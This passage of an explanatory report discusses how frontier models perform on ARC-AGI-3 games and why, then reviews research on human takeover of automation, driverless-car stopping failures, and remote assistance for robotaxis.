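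TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard one. Much of the shortfall in the Standard harness therefore seems to have come from lost information rather than an inability to work out the rules. The software at Tempe, and in the Waymo that lost sight of an officer, also discarded information it still needed. A company that puts a general model in a car can choose to preserve the model's working, so the higher score is more relevant there, although the Standard score is better for comparing companies' models.

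ARC Prize has good reason to be strict about harnesses. In an early trial, researchers wrote a harness with strategies based on a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. That harness supplied human insight into particular games, whereas the Provider Adapter supplies only memory.

The latest scores are at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent on 17 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list gives one figure per model and does not specify the harness, so these scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7.

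### How new are the games by now?

A benchmark of unfamiliar tasks becomes a weaker test if companies train their models on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two previous versions of the benchmark. When Google's Gemini 3 took an older version, it used the test's colours for two numbers, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt contained no colour names and did not mention the test. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore keeps most of the new games private and makes them differ from the public ones.

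That stops a model from memorising the games but not from practising on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before making a move in a puzzle built from common mechanics, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

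Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Both points are fair. Ning tested Opus 5, which Astra and its successors have since overtaken by a wide margin. Practice on similar games would make a high score less surprising but not worthless, since people who have played many puzzle games also pick up new ones faster.

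The record of Astra's play is better evidence that it was working out rules than its score is. During the game, it devised a compact notation and used it in its notes to track where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to happen in which order. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, which a system trying moves blindly could not have done.

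### Taking an unknown game for Breakout

Everyday knowledge can also make a model worse at an unfamiliar task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two models from earlier in 2026, both of which scored below 1 per cent. The models repeatedly treated a new game as an old one, such as Tetris, Pong or Frogger. GPT-5.5 played one game as though it were Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to smash bricks, when the task was to combine keys. It built a complete theory of the game from a slight visual resemblance and used up its moves on the wrong things.

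The models usually detected what changed on the screen. Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that one control rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then dip it. The driving cases show much the same gap between detecting an event and understanding what it means for the task.

Success could make a mistake harder to correct. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this not to matter. On the second level it did matter, and the model held on to the theory and never recovered. (AI coding tools did the first reading of these records and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate mode that prompted it to describe its reasoning, so they may not match what it did in its scored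 runs.)

Some of these errors are the price of using expectations at all. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that of every 1,000 people near a road with an arm raised, 1 is directing traffic and 999 are doing something else, such as hailing a taxi. The odds are 1 to 999. Now suppose that a bright jacket is 50 times as common among those directing traffic. For a person with a raised arm and a bright jacket, the odds become

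1 × 50 to 999

or about a 5 per cent chance that the person is directing traffic. The best guess is still "no", and on the occasions when the person really is directing traffic, that guess is wrong. The reasoning contains no mistake. It goes wrong in the rare case because the case is rare.

More evidence can overcome the expectation. If the cross-traffic has also stopped, and that too is 50 times as common when somebody is directing traffic, the odds become 2,500 to 999, or about 71 per cent. This calculation assumes the two clues are independent. A car also doesn't have to act on its best guess, since even a 5 per cent chance that somebody is giving it an order may be a good reason to slow down and keep checking.

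The models in the replays kept their first guess while evidence against it built up, which is less defensible. The risk is greater for a model that handles pictures badly, as most of the open-weight models in the *STATUS Bench* tests did. When the picture contributes so little, the most plausible answer is whatever is usual. That answer will be right on most streets, where a red light means stop, but at a junction where an officer has overruled the light it will be wrong and sound just as fluent.

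A driver who relies on memory to place lane lines hidden by snow makes the same mistake if a road crew moved the lane last week.

### A world that waits

ARC-AGI-3 changes only when the player acts, so a model has unlimited time to reason. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres during three seconds of reasoning. NVIDIA cut the time from camera input to finished path to 99 milliseconds, in which the car covers 2 metres. That is fast enough to be useful, but NVIDIA used a model it had built for driving, not one like Astra.

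Models small enough to run cheaply have not shown the same ability with new games. On ARC Prize's list for October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored between 2.5 and 6 per cent, although all three scored above 60 per cent on the previous version of the test. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. For now, the models that are best at working out unfamiliar rules are the hardest to put in a car, though this may be temporary because prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly.

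Players of these games can also learn by trial and error. They can press a control to find out what it does, and many games let them undo a move. A taxi can't safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it, so it would have to rely only on observation and general knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately excludes most general knowledge, so although it is a good test of whether a system can work out new rules, it is a poor test of whether the system knows what police officers want.

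A system can save time by reasoning at length only when a scene needs it. NVIDIA mentions AdaThinkDrive, a 2025 system trained to choose between a quick response and a slower one. But that choice again depends on recognising that the scene is unusual.

Such a model is also difficult to check. Investigators can read its written reasoning after an accident, which they can't do with a network that goes straight from pictures to steering. But the text is not a rule that the car carries out. NVIDIA had to train Alpamayo-R1 specifically to make its path match its reasoning. This raised the measured agreement between them by 37 per cent, so the two must often have differed before. The same training improved the quality of the reasoning by 45 per cent, but the judge was another AI model, which could have some of the same blind spots. Engineers can't inspect this reasoning the way they could inspect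 the 737 MAX's nose-down rule, because the model generates new text for each scene.

### Cummings's claim after five years

Cummings argued in 2021 that machine learning "fundamentally lacks the ability to leverage top-down reasoning". She added that deep-learning algorithms can detect patterns but "lack any sense of causality", which they would need in new situations. Her claims about what machine learning can do are no longer true. Astra formed rules for games that nobody had explained to it and used them to choose actions, which required it to predict the actions' effects.

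Even the earlier models' failures count against her claim, because a model that mistakes an unknown game for Breakout is reasoning from the top down, though badly.

Her claim holds up much better for the automation on the road. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected publicly reported incidents from 2022 to 2026 in which driverless cars blocked ambulances, drove through emergency scenes or moved off during a police stop. They conclude that such cars still have difficulty recognising human authority and interpreting instructions. They argue that this is partly because the software is usually divided into perception, planning and control, with no explicit place for a person whose orders override the traffic rules. Their cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, with no count of the encounters that went well, so they show that the weakness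 exists but not how common it is.

No one has yet tested whether the ability that leading models have shown in games would carry over to a moving car. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. NVIDIA's results concern the planned path, and its gains came from a model far smaller than the leading ones. Cummings's warning against treating a demonstration as a test applies to both the games and NVIDIA's results.

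A direct test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in a detail that changes the right action. For example, an officer might beckon to the car in one scene and to a colleague across the street in the other. A model that relied on what usually happens would choose the same action in both scenes and be right half the time, however well it described the junction.

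## Can a person take over in time?

Makers often rely on a person to handle situations their software can't interpret. A level 3 car signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and an autopilot that reaches its limits returns control to the pilots. This works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and acts in time.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument against counting on a person to take over in time. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where control-room operators monitor an automated process.

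In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer can automate only the tasks that somebody knows how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, including handling abnormal conditions, which is the hardest part of the job.

Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for those conditions. A skilled operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a novice. When the output swings, the operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the plants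 of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills.

Better automation makes this problem worse because drivers get less practice at taking over. If a car needs its driver to step in once every 5,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year takes over a little more than twice a year. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, that driver takes over about once every four years.

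People are also bad at monitoring a system between emergencies. Bainbridge cites the vigilance experiments of N. H. Mackworth, who had people watch for rare signals, such as a pointer that occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. She concludes that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators can rely on an automatic alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

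Bainbridge sees a more serious irony in asking a person to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person checking it can't follow the calculation as it happens and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own for the paper. Her argument is also stronger for some systems than for others. If operators can shut a plant down easily and cheaply, she recommends an automatic shutdown, which removes most of the difficulty. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and a car on a fast road can stop, but perhaps not safely.

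### Watching a machine that usually works

People tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

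This behaviour makes some sense, because a pilot with a radio call to answer and a chart to read gains little from rechecking a display that has been right many times before. The habit does no harm on most flights, which is partly why it is so hard to break.

Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on an automated aid's advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied both problems at the first failure after a long run of correct performance. They compared wrong advice, which people may follow, with missing advice, which leaves people who have stopped checking for themselves unaware of a problem. A person supervising a car could face either kind of failure at a closed lane, where the display might show the lane as open or show nothing.

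Someone who keeps watching a task may still understand it less well than someone who is doing it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend decisions. When the program failed, the people using it were slow to make decisions themselves. This delay was associated with poor situation awareness, which means knowing what is around, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who kept more control over the task lost less of this awareness.

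Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause is a shift from active to passive processing. If they are right, telling people to pay attention is only a partial remedy, because people can watch the whole time and still process what they see passively, like a passenger who looks out of the window for a whole journey but can't retrace the route.

### Does better automation make failures worse?

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments to find out how automating more of a task affects human performance. It ranked systems by their degree of automation, which is higher if a system covers later stages of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or does more within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the system worked and worse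 when it failed. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a smaller study, fits this pattern. In its experiment, 30 people worked with various mixtures of human and computer control. They benefited when the computer carried out the actions, but only under normal conditions. After a failure, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

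More automation can still be the safer choice, even if operators miss a larger share of its failures. If a system fails 100 times and its operators miss 10 per cent of the failures, 10 go uncaught. If a more automated replacement fails only 10 times and its operators miss half, 5 go uncaught.

The trade-off also has critics. David Kaber, who studies how people work with automation, was concerned that individual experiments show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning, who also wrote the critique of the term "automation failure", doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex technology is fundamentally different from simple technology, and that nobody can deduce its behaviour from general rules. They would rather base design principles on research in complex settings. Wickens (2017) replies in *Automation Stages & Levels,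 20 Years After* that researchers can address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others.

Wickens's defence is modest, and the critics have a good point about design. An average over 18 experiments is reasonable evidence of a tendency, but the designer of a particular cockpit can't use it to predict how much performance the pilots will lose.

### Seconds and metres

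In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, that measured how quickly drivers took over. They counted the time from an alert, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button.

The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, a car travels 82 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds, in which the car would travel 21 metres, to 19.79 seconds, in which it would travel 594 metres.

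The averages from the different experiments had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, or 44 metres. Individual drivers also differ, and they differ more where the average is long. In the experiment with the slowest average, the standard deviation between responses was 9.3 seconds, or 279 metres at the same speed.

Much of the variation in takeover times reflects how quickly drivers thought they had to act. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest experiment, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position first, so a long takeover time may be a sign of care. Age made no consistent difference to takeover time, even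 when studies compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy.

Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton that gives average takeover times for the four most common time budgets. A time budget is the time between the alert and the point where the automation reaches its limit. If that limit is a stationary obstacle, the formula used for the Tempe crash, *a* = *v* / 2*t*, gives the braking the driver needs in the time left.

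| Time budget (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Time left (s) | Braking needed to stop from 30 m/s (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 | 3.8 |

With 3 seconds' warning, the average driver reacts quickly but still has to brake almost as hard as a dry road allows. With 7 seconds, the same driver needs only firm braking. A slower driver who takes 5 of the 7 seconds to start braking must decelerate at 7.5 m/s², nearly as hard as the average driver with a 4-second warning.

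Zhang and colleagues discuss one review that considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. To give a driver 7 to 10 seconds at 30 metres per second, the car would have to recognise the trouble 210 to 300 metres ahead. Uber's revised software, re-run on the Tempe data, recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, a distance the car would cover in less than 3 seconds at 30 metres per second.

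Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages are a poor guide to those. The published averages also leave out people who never reacted, so they make takeovers look faster than they are. On the other hand, only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less urgency because they know they can't get hurt.

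### Hands on the wheel

These studies measure the time until the driver operates a control. In many of them, that means turning the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing what is wrong.

Before taking over, the driver has to look up, see the road, get their hands and feet into position and choose what to do. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which moving the arms from another activity to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. But understanding the road is much harder than understanding an alert. Someone who has been driving all along knows that a motorcyclist who was overtaking a moment ago is now in the blind spot. A driver who has just put down a phone can't know this from looking at the empty mirror.

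Bainbridge noticed the same problem in manually run plants. Operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Beyond the current readings, they were building up predictions and decisions that they would need later. A driver can grasp a road far faster than an operator can grasp a chemical plant, but both have only minimal information if they have to act at once.

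Takeover time can be a misleading measure. Several of the studies found that drivers with a short time budget or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard. Experimenters could judge takeovers better by also recording how close the car came to a collision and how violently it moved, and Zhang and colleagues ask them to publish such measures.

Automation frees a driver's attention, and what the driver does with it before taking over matters a great deal. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers who did other things while the car drove had worse situation awareness than people driving by hand. Automation could improve drivers' awareness when researchers asked them to look out for objects around them.

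### Failures that give no warning

In most of these experiments, the driver got an alert. But a car that doesn't detect its own problem, like the one waiting at the red light, gives no alert. This is a silent failure, and the driver has to notice it without help.

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with an alert than without one. That figure probably understates the benefit of an alert. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without an alert, and these involved an event on the road that could prompt the driver to act. Times were measured from the start of the event, and the averages excluded drivers who missed it altogether. In a level 3 car, where the driver is allowed to read a book, a driver who gets no alert may not take over at all.

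Aviation offers a better measurement, although in this case a person failed silently, not an automated system. In a United Airlines simulator study, the captain pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft crashed in the simulation. These pilots were trained, sat beside the captain, and were supposed to be monitoring the approach.

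Some automation hides a developing fault. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would normally have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot corrected for this until it no longer could. By then, the crew had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Bainbridge had described this mechanism two years earlier. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by holding the readings steady until the trend is beyond control. She therefore wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously" rather than gradually, although engineers often admire gradual failure.

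### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which discusses both the United study and the 747 case, argues that people blame automation for problems caused by poor feedback. Norman asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the 747 to a human first officer. As the engine lost power, the first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction. To the captain, the flying is equally automatic whether a person or a machine does it, but only the person would mention that something is odd.

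Norman supports this with an incident from 1987. At 35,000 feet, a flight engineer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all the engines were drawing from another. He told the captain, though he did not know the cause. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the resulting imbalance of about 2,000 pounds without alerting the crew.

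The information had been in front of the crew, because this autopilot physically moved the wheel. Norman concludes that data on a display aren't feedback unless something draws attention to them. He considers the automation of his time intelligent enough to take over routine control, but not to handle every abnormality or to comment on one as a colleague would. He would make it either simpler or much more intelligent.

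Norman's diagnosis fits these incidents well, but it addresses only part of Bainbridge's argument. Although good feedback helps people notice trouble and stay informed, it doesn't give them practice in flying by hand. Norman also concedes that nobody yet knew how to provide feedback in a natural way, and he warns against the obvious method of adding alarms, since crews already had too many unreliable ones.

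Norman's remedy of better feedback is much easier to apply when a machine is working unusually hard than when it has misinterpreted the situation. An autopilot correcting for a dead engine can measure how hard it is working, and an engineer can set it to report unusual effort. Software that has classified a closed lane as open may be working no harder than usual, so the same measurement may not reveal the error.

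Researchers still disagree about what causes automation surprise, in which a system does something its users did not expect. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two competing explanations. Researchers who favor the first look for where the operator fell short of a standard for how an individual should think. Those who favor the second hold that people and equipment build up understanding together, so they examine the culture, the older equipment still in service and what the crew could have known.

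Dekker favours the broader explanation, and the accident he discusses supports it. The crew had no suitable training, guidance or documents for the surprise, and were unlikely to have met it in service. The 737 MAX pilots were in a similar position because their manuals left out MCAS. Neither crew could have learned the missing information by monitoring more diligently. Closer monitoring could have helped the Tempe operator, however, so the individual explanation is still useful in some cases.

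### What helps

Zhang and colleagues calculated how much various conditions changed the average takeover time within the same study, which is fairer than comparing times from different experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | 1.41 s faster | 42 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster | 30 m |
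| An alert the driver can anticipate | 0.54 s faster | 16 m |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | 0.29 s slower | 9 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower | 36 m |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower | 40 m |

The figures for sound and vibration, anticipation, and closed eyes each rest on five or fewer studies. The delay caused by a handheld device is better established, because the researchers found it with all three of their methods of analysis. They recommend forbidding handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible and putting any entertainment on a mounted display.

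These results give some support to staged alerts, which begin with an early notice and become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. The notice lets the driver anticipate the takeover, and a later sound or vibration reaches a driver who isn't looking at the display. Alerts that indicate where the hazard is did not make takeovers faster on average, though they may help drivers choose the right response.

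Training on failures also appears to help, since people took control a full second faster on their second takeover. But that takeover usually came in the same session, sometimes in the same scenario, so expecting a failure may explain as much of the gain as skill does. The experiments don't show whether the gain lasts two years.

Bainbridge wanted operators to run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or to practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, but trainers can surprise trainees with faults they don't know about and teach general ways of working out what is wrong. She thought it ironic to drill operators in following procedures and then rely on their intelligence in situations the procedures didn't cover.

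Driver monitoring uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head, and warns the driver after too long a look away from the road. Bainbridge mentions a 1981 proposal that a computer should follow operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly. The main advantage of monitoring is that it doesn't depend on the car detecting its own failure. A monitor could have sounded during the Tempe operator's last glance down, which lasted about 5 seconds, even while the driving software was mislabelling the pedestrian. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time.

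A camera can measure where drivers look, but not whether they understand what they see. It is more useful at level 2, where looking away is a fault that the system can correct, than at level 3, where looking away is allowed and a monitor can check little more than whether somebody is awake and in the seat. Researchers disagree about how much correction level 2 drivers need. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, while others did not.

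Zhang and colleagues think engineers would gain more by giving drivers extra time than by inventing new kinds of alert. They suggest sensors that detect trouble further ahead and cars that pass warnings to one another. Bainbridge gave the operator no part in handling failures that develop within a few seconds. She called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

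## When must a human intervene, and how?

Many situations develop slowly enough for a person to help. A driverless taxi that has stopped in front of a police officer can wait a minute for advice, as long as something brings a person in. Designers can arrange this in three ways. The system can request help, a person can notice that something is wrong, or a rule written in advance can forbid automated operation in certain weather or places, or for certain tasks.

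| What brings a person in | When it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The system requests help | The software registers a difficulty, such as two signs that contradict each other. | Scenes that the software has misread without any sign of trouble |
| A person notices | Somebody is watching, knows what should happen and can do something about it. | Anything that happens while nobody is watching or the watcher trusts the machine |
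| An advance rule applies | Staff can check the condition beforehand, such as a forecast of snow. | Hazards that nobody listed, and changes too recent for staff to know about |

If an automated system can request human help, nobody has to watch it while things go well. But these requests depend on self-monitoring, which is unreliable. Waymo's software misclassified its cars as holding up a stopped school bus, so it had no reason to request help.

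A person can notice things the software has no category for, as Petrov did in 1983. With a driverless taxi, the people best placed to notice are often passengers, pedestrians and police officers, who have no ready way to control the car. Tandon and colleagues point out that an officer can override such a car only through remote assistance or a manual takeover procedure. Both take time and give emergency crews more to coordinate.

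A rule set in advance doesn't require anyone to recognise trouble as it develops. However, it stops trips that would have gone well, and somebody has to define when it applies. A ban on driving in heavy rain needs a figure for "heavy", and the rain may start halfway through a trip.

Designers normally combine all three, but they tend to fail together. When police have just closed a road, the map may not show the closure, the software may not recognise the cones, and probably nobody at the company is watching that particular car. If each one independently caught 90 per cent of dangerous situations, only 1 in 1,000 would escape them all, but more escape when the failures coincide.

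### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

Designers also have to decide which jobs to give the machine. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, extends Jens Rasmussen's 1983 division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings adds expertise as a fourth level and argues that people should do more of the task as uncertainty grows from one level to the next.

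| Behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding a heading, height and speed | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding and following the right procedure when an engine light comes on | Possible candidate, if people have established and tested the rules well |
| Knowledge | Choosing between a river and a nearby airport after losing engine power | Automation can help to organise and filter the data |
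| Expertise | Using judgement gained from many different failures | A person decides, with automation as a teammate |

The scheme is useful early in a project because it makes engineers check whether their sensors can supply all the information a skilled person would use. Mining trucks that shuttle between fixed points pass this check easily. They drive so consistently that engineers have to add some variation to keep them from wearing ruts in the road.

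It also encourages designers to divide a task between the person and the automation rather than assign it all to one of them. When a US Airways A320 lost power in both engines in 2009, the captain decided to land on the Hudson River, and the flight software helped keep the aircraft at the right speed and angle for the glide. In another of Cummings's examples, one person supervised several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50 per cent better when that person coached the automation than when it ran without help.

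But the scheme is too coarse to determine when a person should step in. It sorts tasks, and a single trip can include all four kinds. A car may be holding its lane, which is a skill, when it reaches a junction with contradictory signs. The scheme assigns that junction to an expert, but something still has to detect that the car has reached it.

The division of work between machines and people has also changed. In 2014 Cummings considered a traffic officer's gestures extremely difficult for a driverless car, but Waymo's cars now follow them at least some of the time.

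A designer also cannot assume that the person has the expertise to intervene. Cummings cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused false readings. In her account, the pilots lacked the knowledge and experience to cope with the uncertainty.

The scheme also leaves out how much harm a mistake could do. At the same level of uncertainty, software can guess which of two songs a listener would prefer but should not guess whether a road is closed.

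### When asking is worth the cost

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) deals with machines that may decline to classify an input. Suppose that the machine's answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, that a mistake costs *E*, and that asking a person costs *A*. Acting then costs *p* × *E* on average, and asking costs *A*. The machine should ask when *p* × *E* is larger than *A*, or

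*p* > *A* / *E*

If a mistake costs 100 and asking costs 2, the machine should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 per cent.

This assumes that the person is always right. If the person is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and each of those errors also costs 100, asking costs 2 + 5 = 7 on average and the threshold rises to 7 per cent. A machine with a 4 per cent chance of error should then act on its own answer, since asking would raise the expected cost from 4 to 7.

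Checking cases close to the threshold is also dull. With the threshold at 2 per cent, 100 cases just above it contain about two mistakes, so somebody has to check 98 correct answers to find them. People don't do this kind of monitoring well, and if their error rate rises as a result, the threshold should rise too.

Chow's rule depends on accurate estimates of the chance and cost of an error. Software that puts its chance of error at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will keep cases that it should pass to a human. The cost of an error depends on the situation, so software that hasn't recognised an ambulance behind its vehicle will get both the label and the cost wrong.

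The human's answer must also arrive in time. A car travelling at 40 mph towards a flood 90 metres away reaches the water in 5 seconds. A remote assistant who needs 30 seconds to reply can't help unless the car stops first. Even a driver in the seat typically needs 2 or 3 seconds to begin responding.

When no one can respond soon enough, the software has to choose between acting and stopping, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose driving on through a confusing junction carries a 3 per cent risk of a mistake that does 100 units of harm, for an average of 3 units. If stopping on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm, the car should stop. If a fire engine is behind it, stopping might do 50 units of harm, and the car should drive on carefully.

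### Stopping as the fallback

Stopping greatly reduces the harm a confused car can do by hitting something. But stopping is safe only if the traffic around the car can adapt, and Tandon and colleagues collected cases where it couldn't. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance heading to the scene. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way by hand.

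In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a neighbourhood of narrow streets. They clustered in the travel lanes and couldn't clear the road. The following year in Austin, an advance rule about severe weather triggered a fallback in which several cars pulled over, as their makers intended, but some stopped in places where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

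These incidents are good evidence that stopping can be dangerous, though they don't show that driving on would have been safer. The car in Austin needed to get out of the ambulance's way, which is harder than braking because the car had to recognise the ambulance, predict its route and find a free space.

Four of the eleven "stopping incidents" listed in the paper involve vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. One is the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, which would have done less harm if it had remained stopped after hitting the woman. A general instruction to stop less would have made those cases worse. Tandon and colleagues instead recommend that cars choose stopping places that keep lanes and ramps clear, and that people be able to guide them from nearby or remotely.

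Somebody then has to get the stopped car moving again. Kröger and Brettin find little about this in existing rules. In Germany, the remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes, accepts one, and may suggest another if the car requests it. In Switzerland, if the car can't leave its stopped position by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it. None of the rules they examined covers what to do with a car whose fault persists.

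According to Kröger and Brettin, a remote supervisor must work out what is happening inside and outside a car they can't see directly, check that the original problem has gone, and plan a way back into traffic. The supervisor may have been idle until then and may be responsible for several cars. Kröger and Brettin think errors are rather likely, though experience should reduce them.

### Help from a distance

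*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) distinguishes three ways a person can support a driverless car from elsewhere, based on how much control the person has. In remote monitoring, the person observes the car and its diagnostic data but can't take over the driving. In remote assistance, the person answers questions or suggests a path, but the car's software still drives. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link.

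The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox chose remote assistance. It fits easily into existing software because the assistant's answer replaces one of the software's judgements, such as whether a lane is open. It also works better over a slow connection than remote driving, in which a delay affects every steering movement.

Assistance works only from a standstill, which is its main limitation. A car that reaches confusing roadworks has to stop, request help and wait, which interrupts the traffic behind it. A remote driver could take control while the car was still moving and drive through. Hans and Walter therefore regard assistance as closer to a last resort than to a full substitute for the missing ability. Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving, and the two base their comparison on reasoning about a freight route, not on an experiment. Their point about stopping still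 holds, because it follows from how assistance works.

A remote driver sees the road through cameras after a short delay and can't feel the car move. Remote driving also takes practice. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) reports that Vay's remote drivers in Las Vegas covered more distance per minute as they gained experience. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 kilometres, and it levelled off after about 400.

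Remote assistance is cheap because a few people can serve many cars. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps about 8 people busy on average. Demand varies from moment to moment, but if the requests are independent, 15 people will be enough about 99 per cent of the time.

Now suppose something makes every car request help after five minutes of driving. The same fleet would need 100 people to answer without delay. If only 10 are on duty, they can answer 20 requests a minute, but the cars initially make 200. Waiting cars make no further requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then most of the fleet is in it. After about 20 minutes, roughly 100 cars would be driving and nearly 900 would be stopped. Each car would wait about 45 minutes for a 30-second answer, then drive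 for another five minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout

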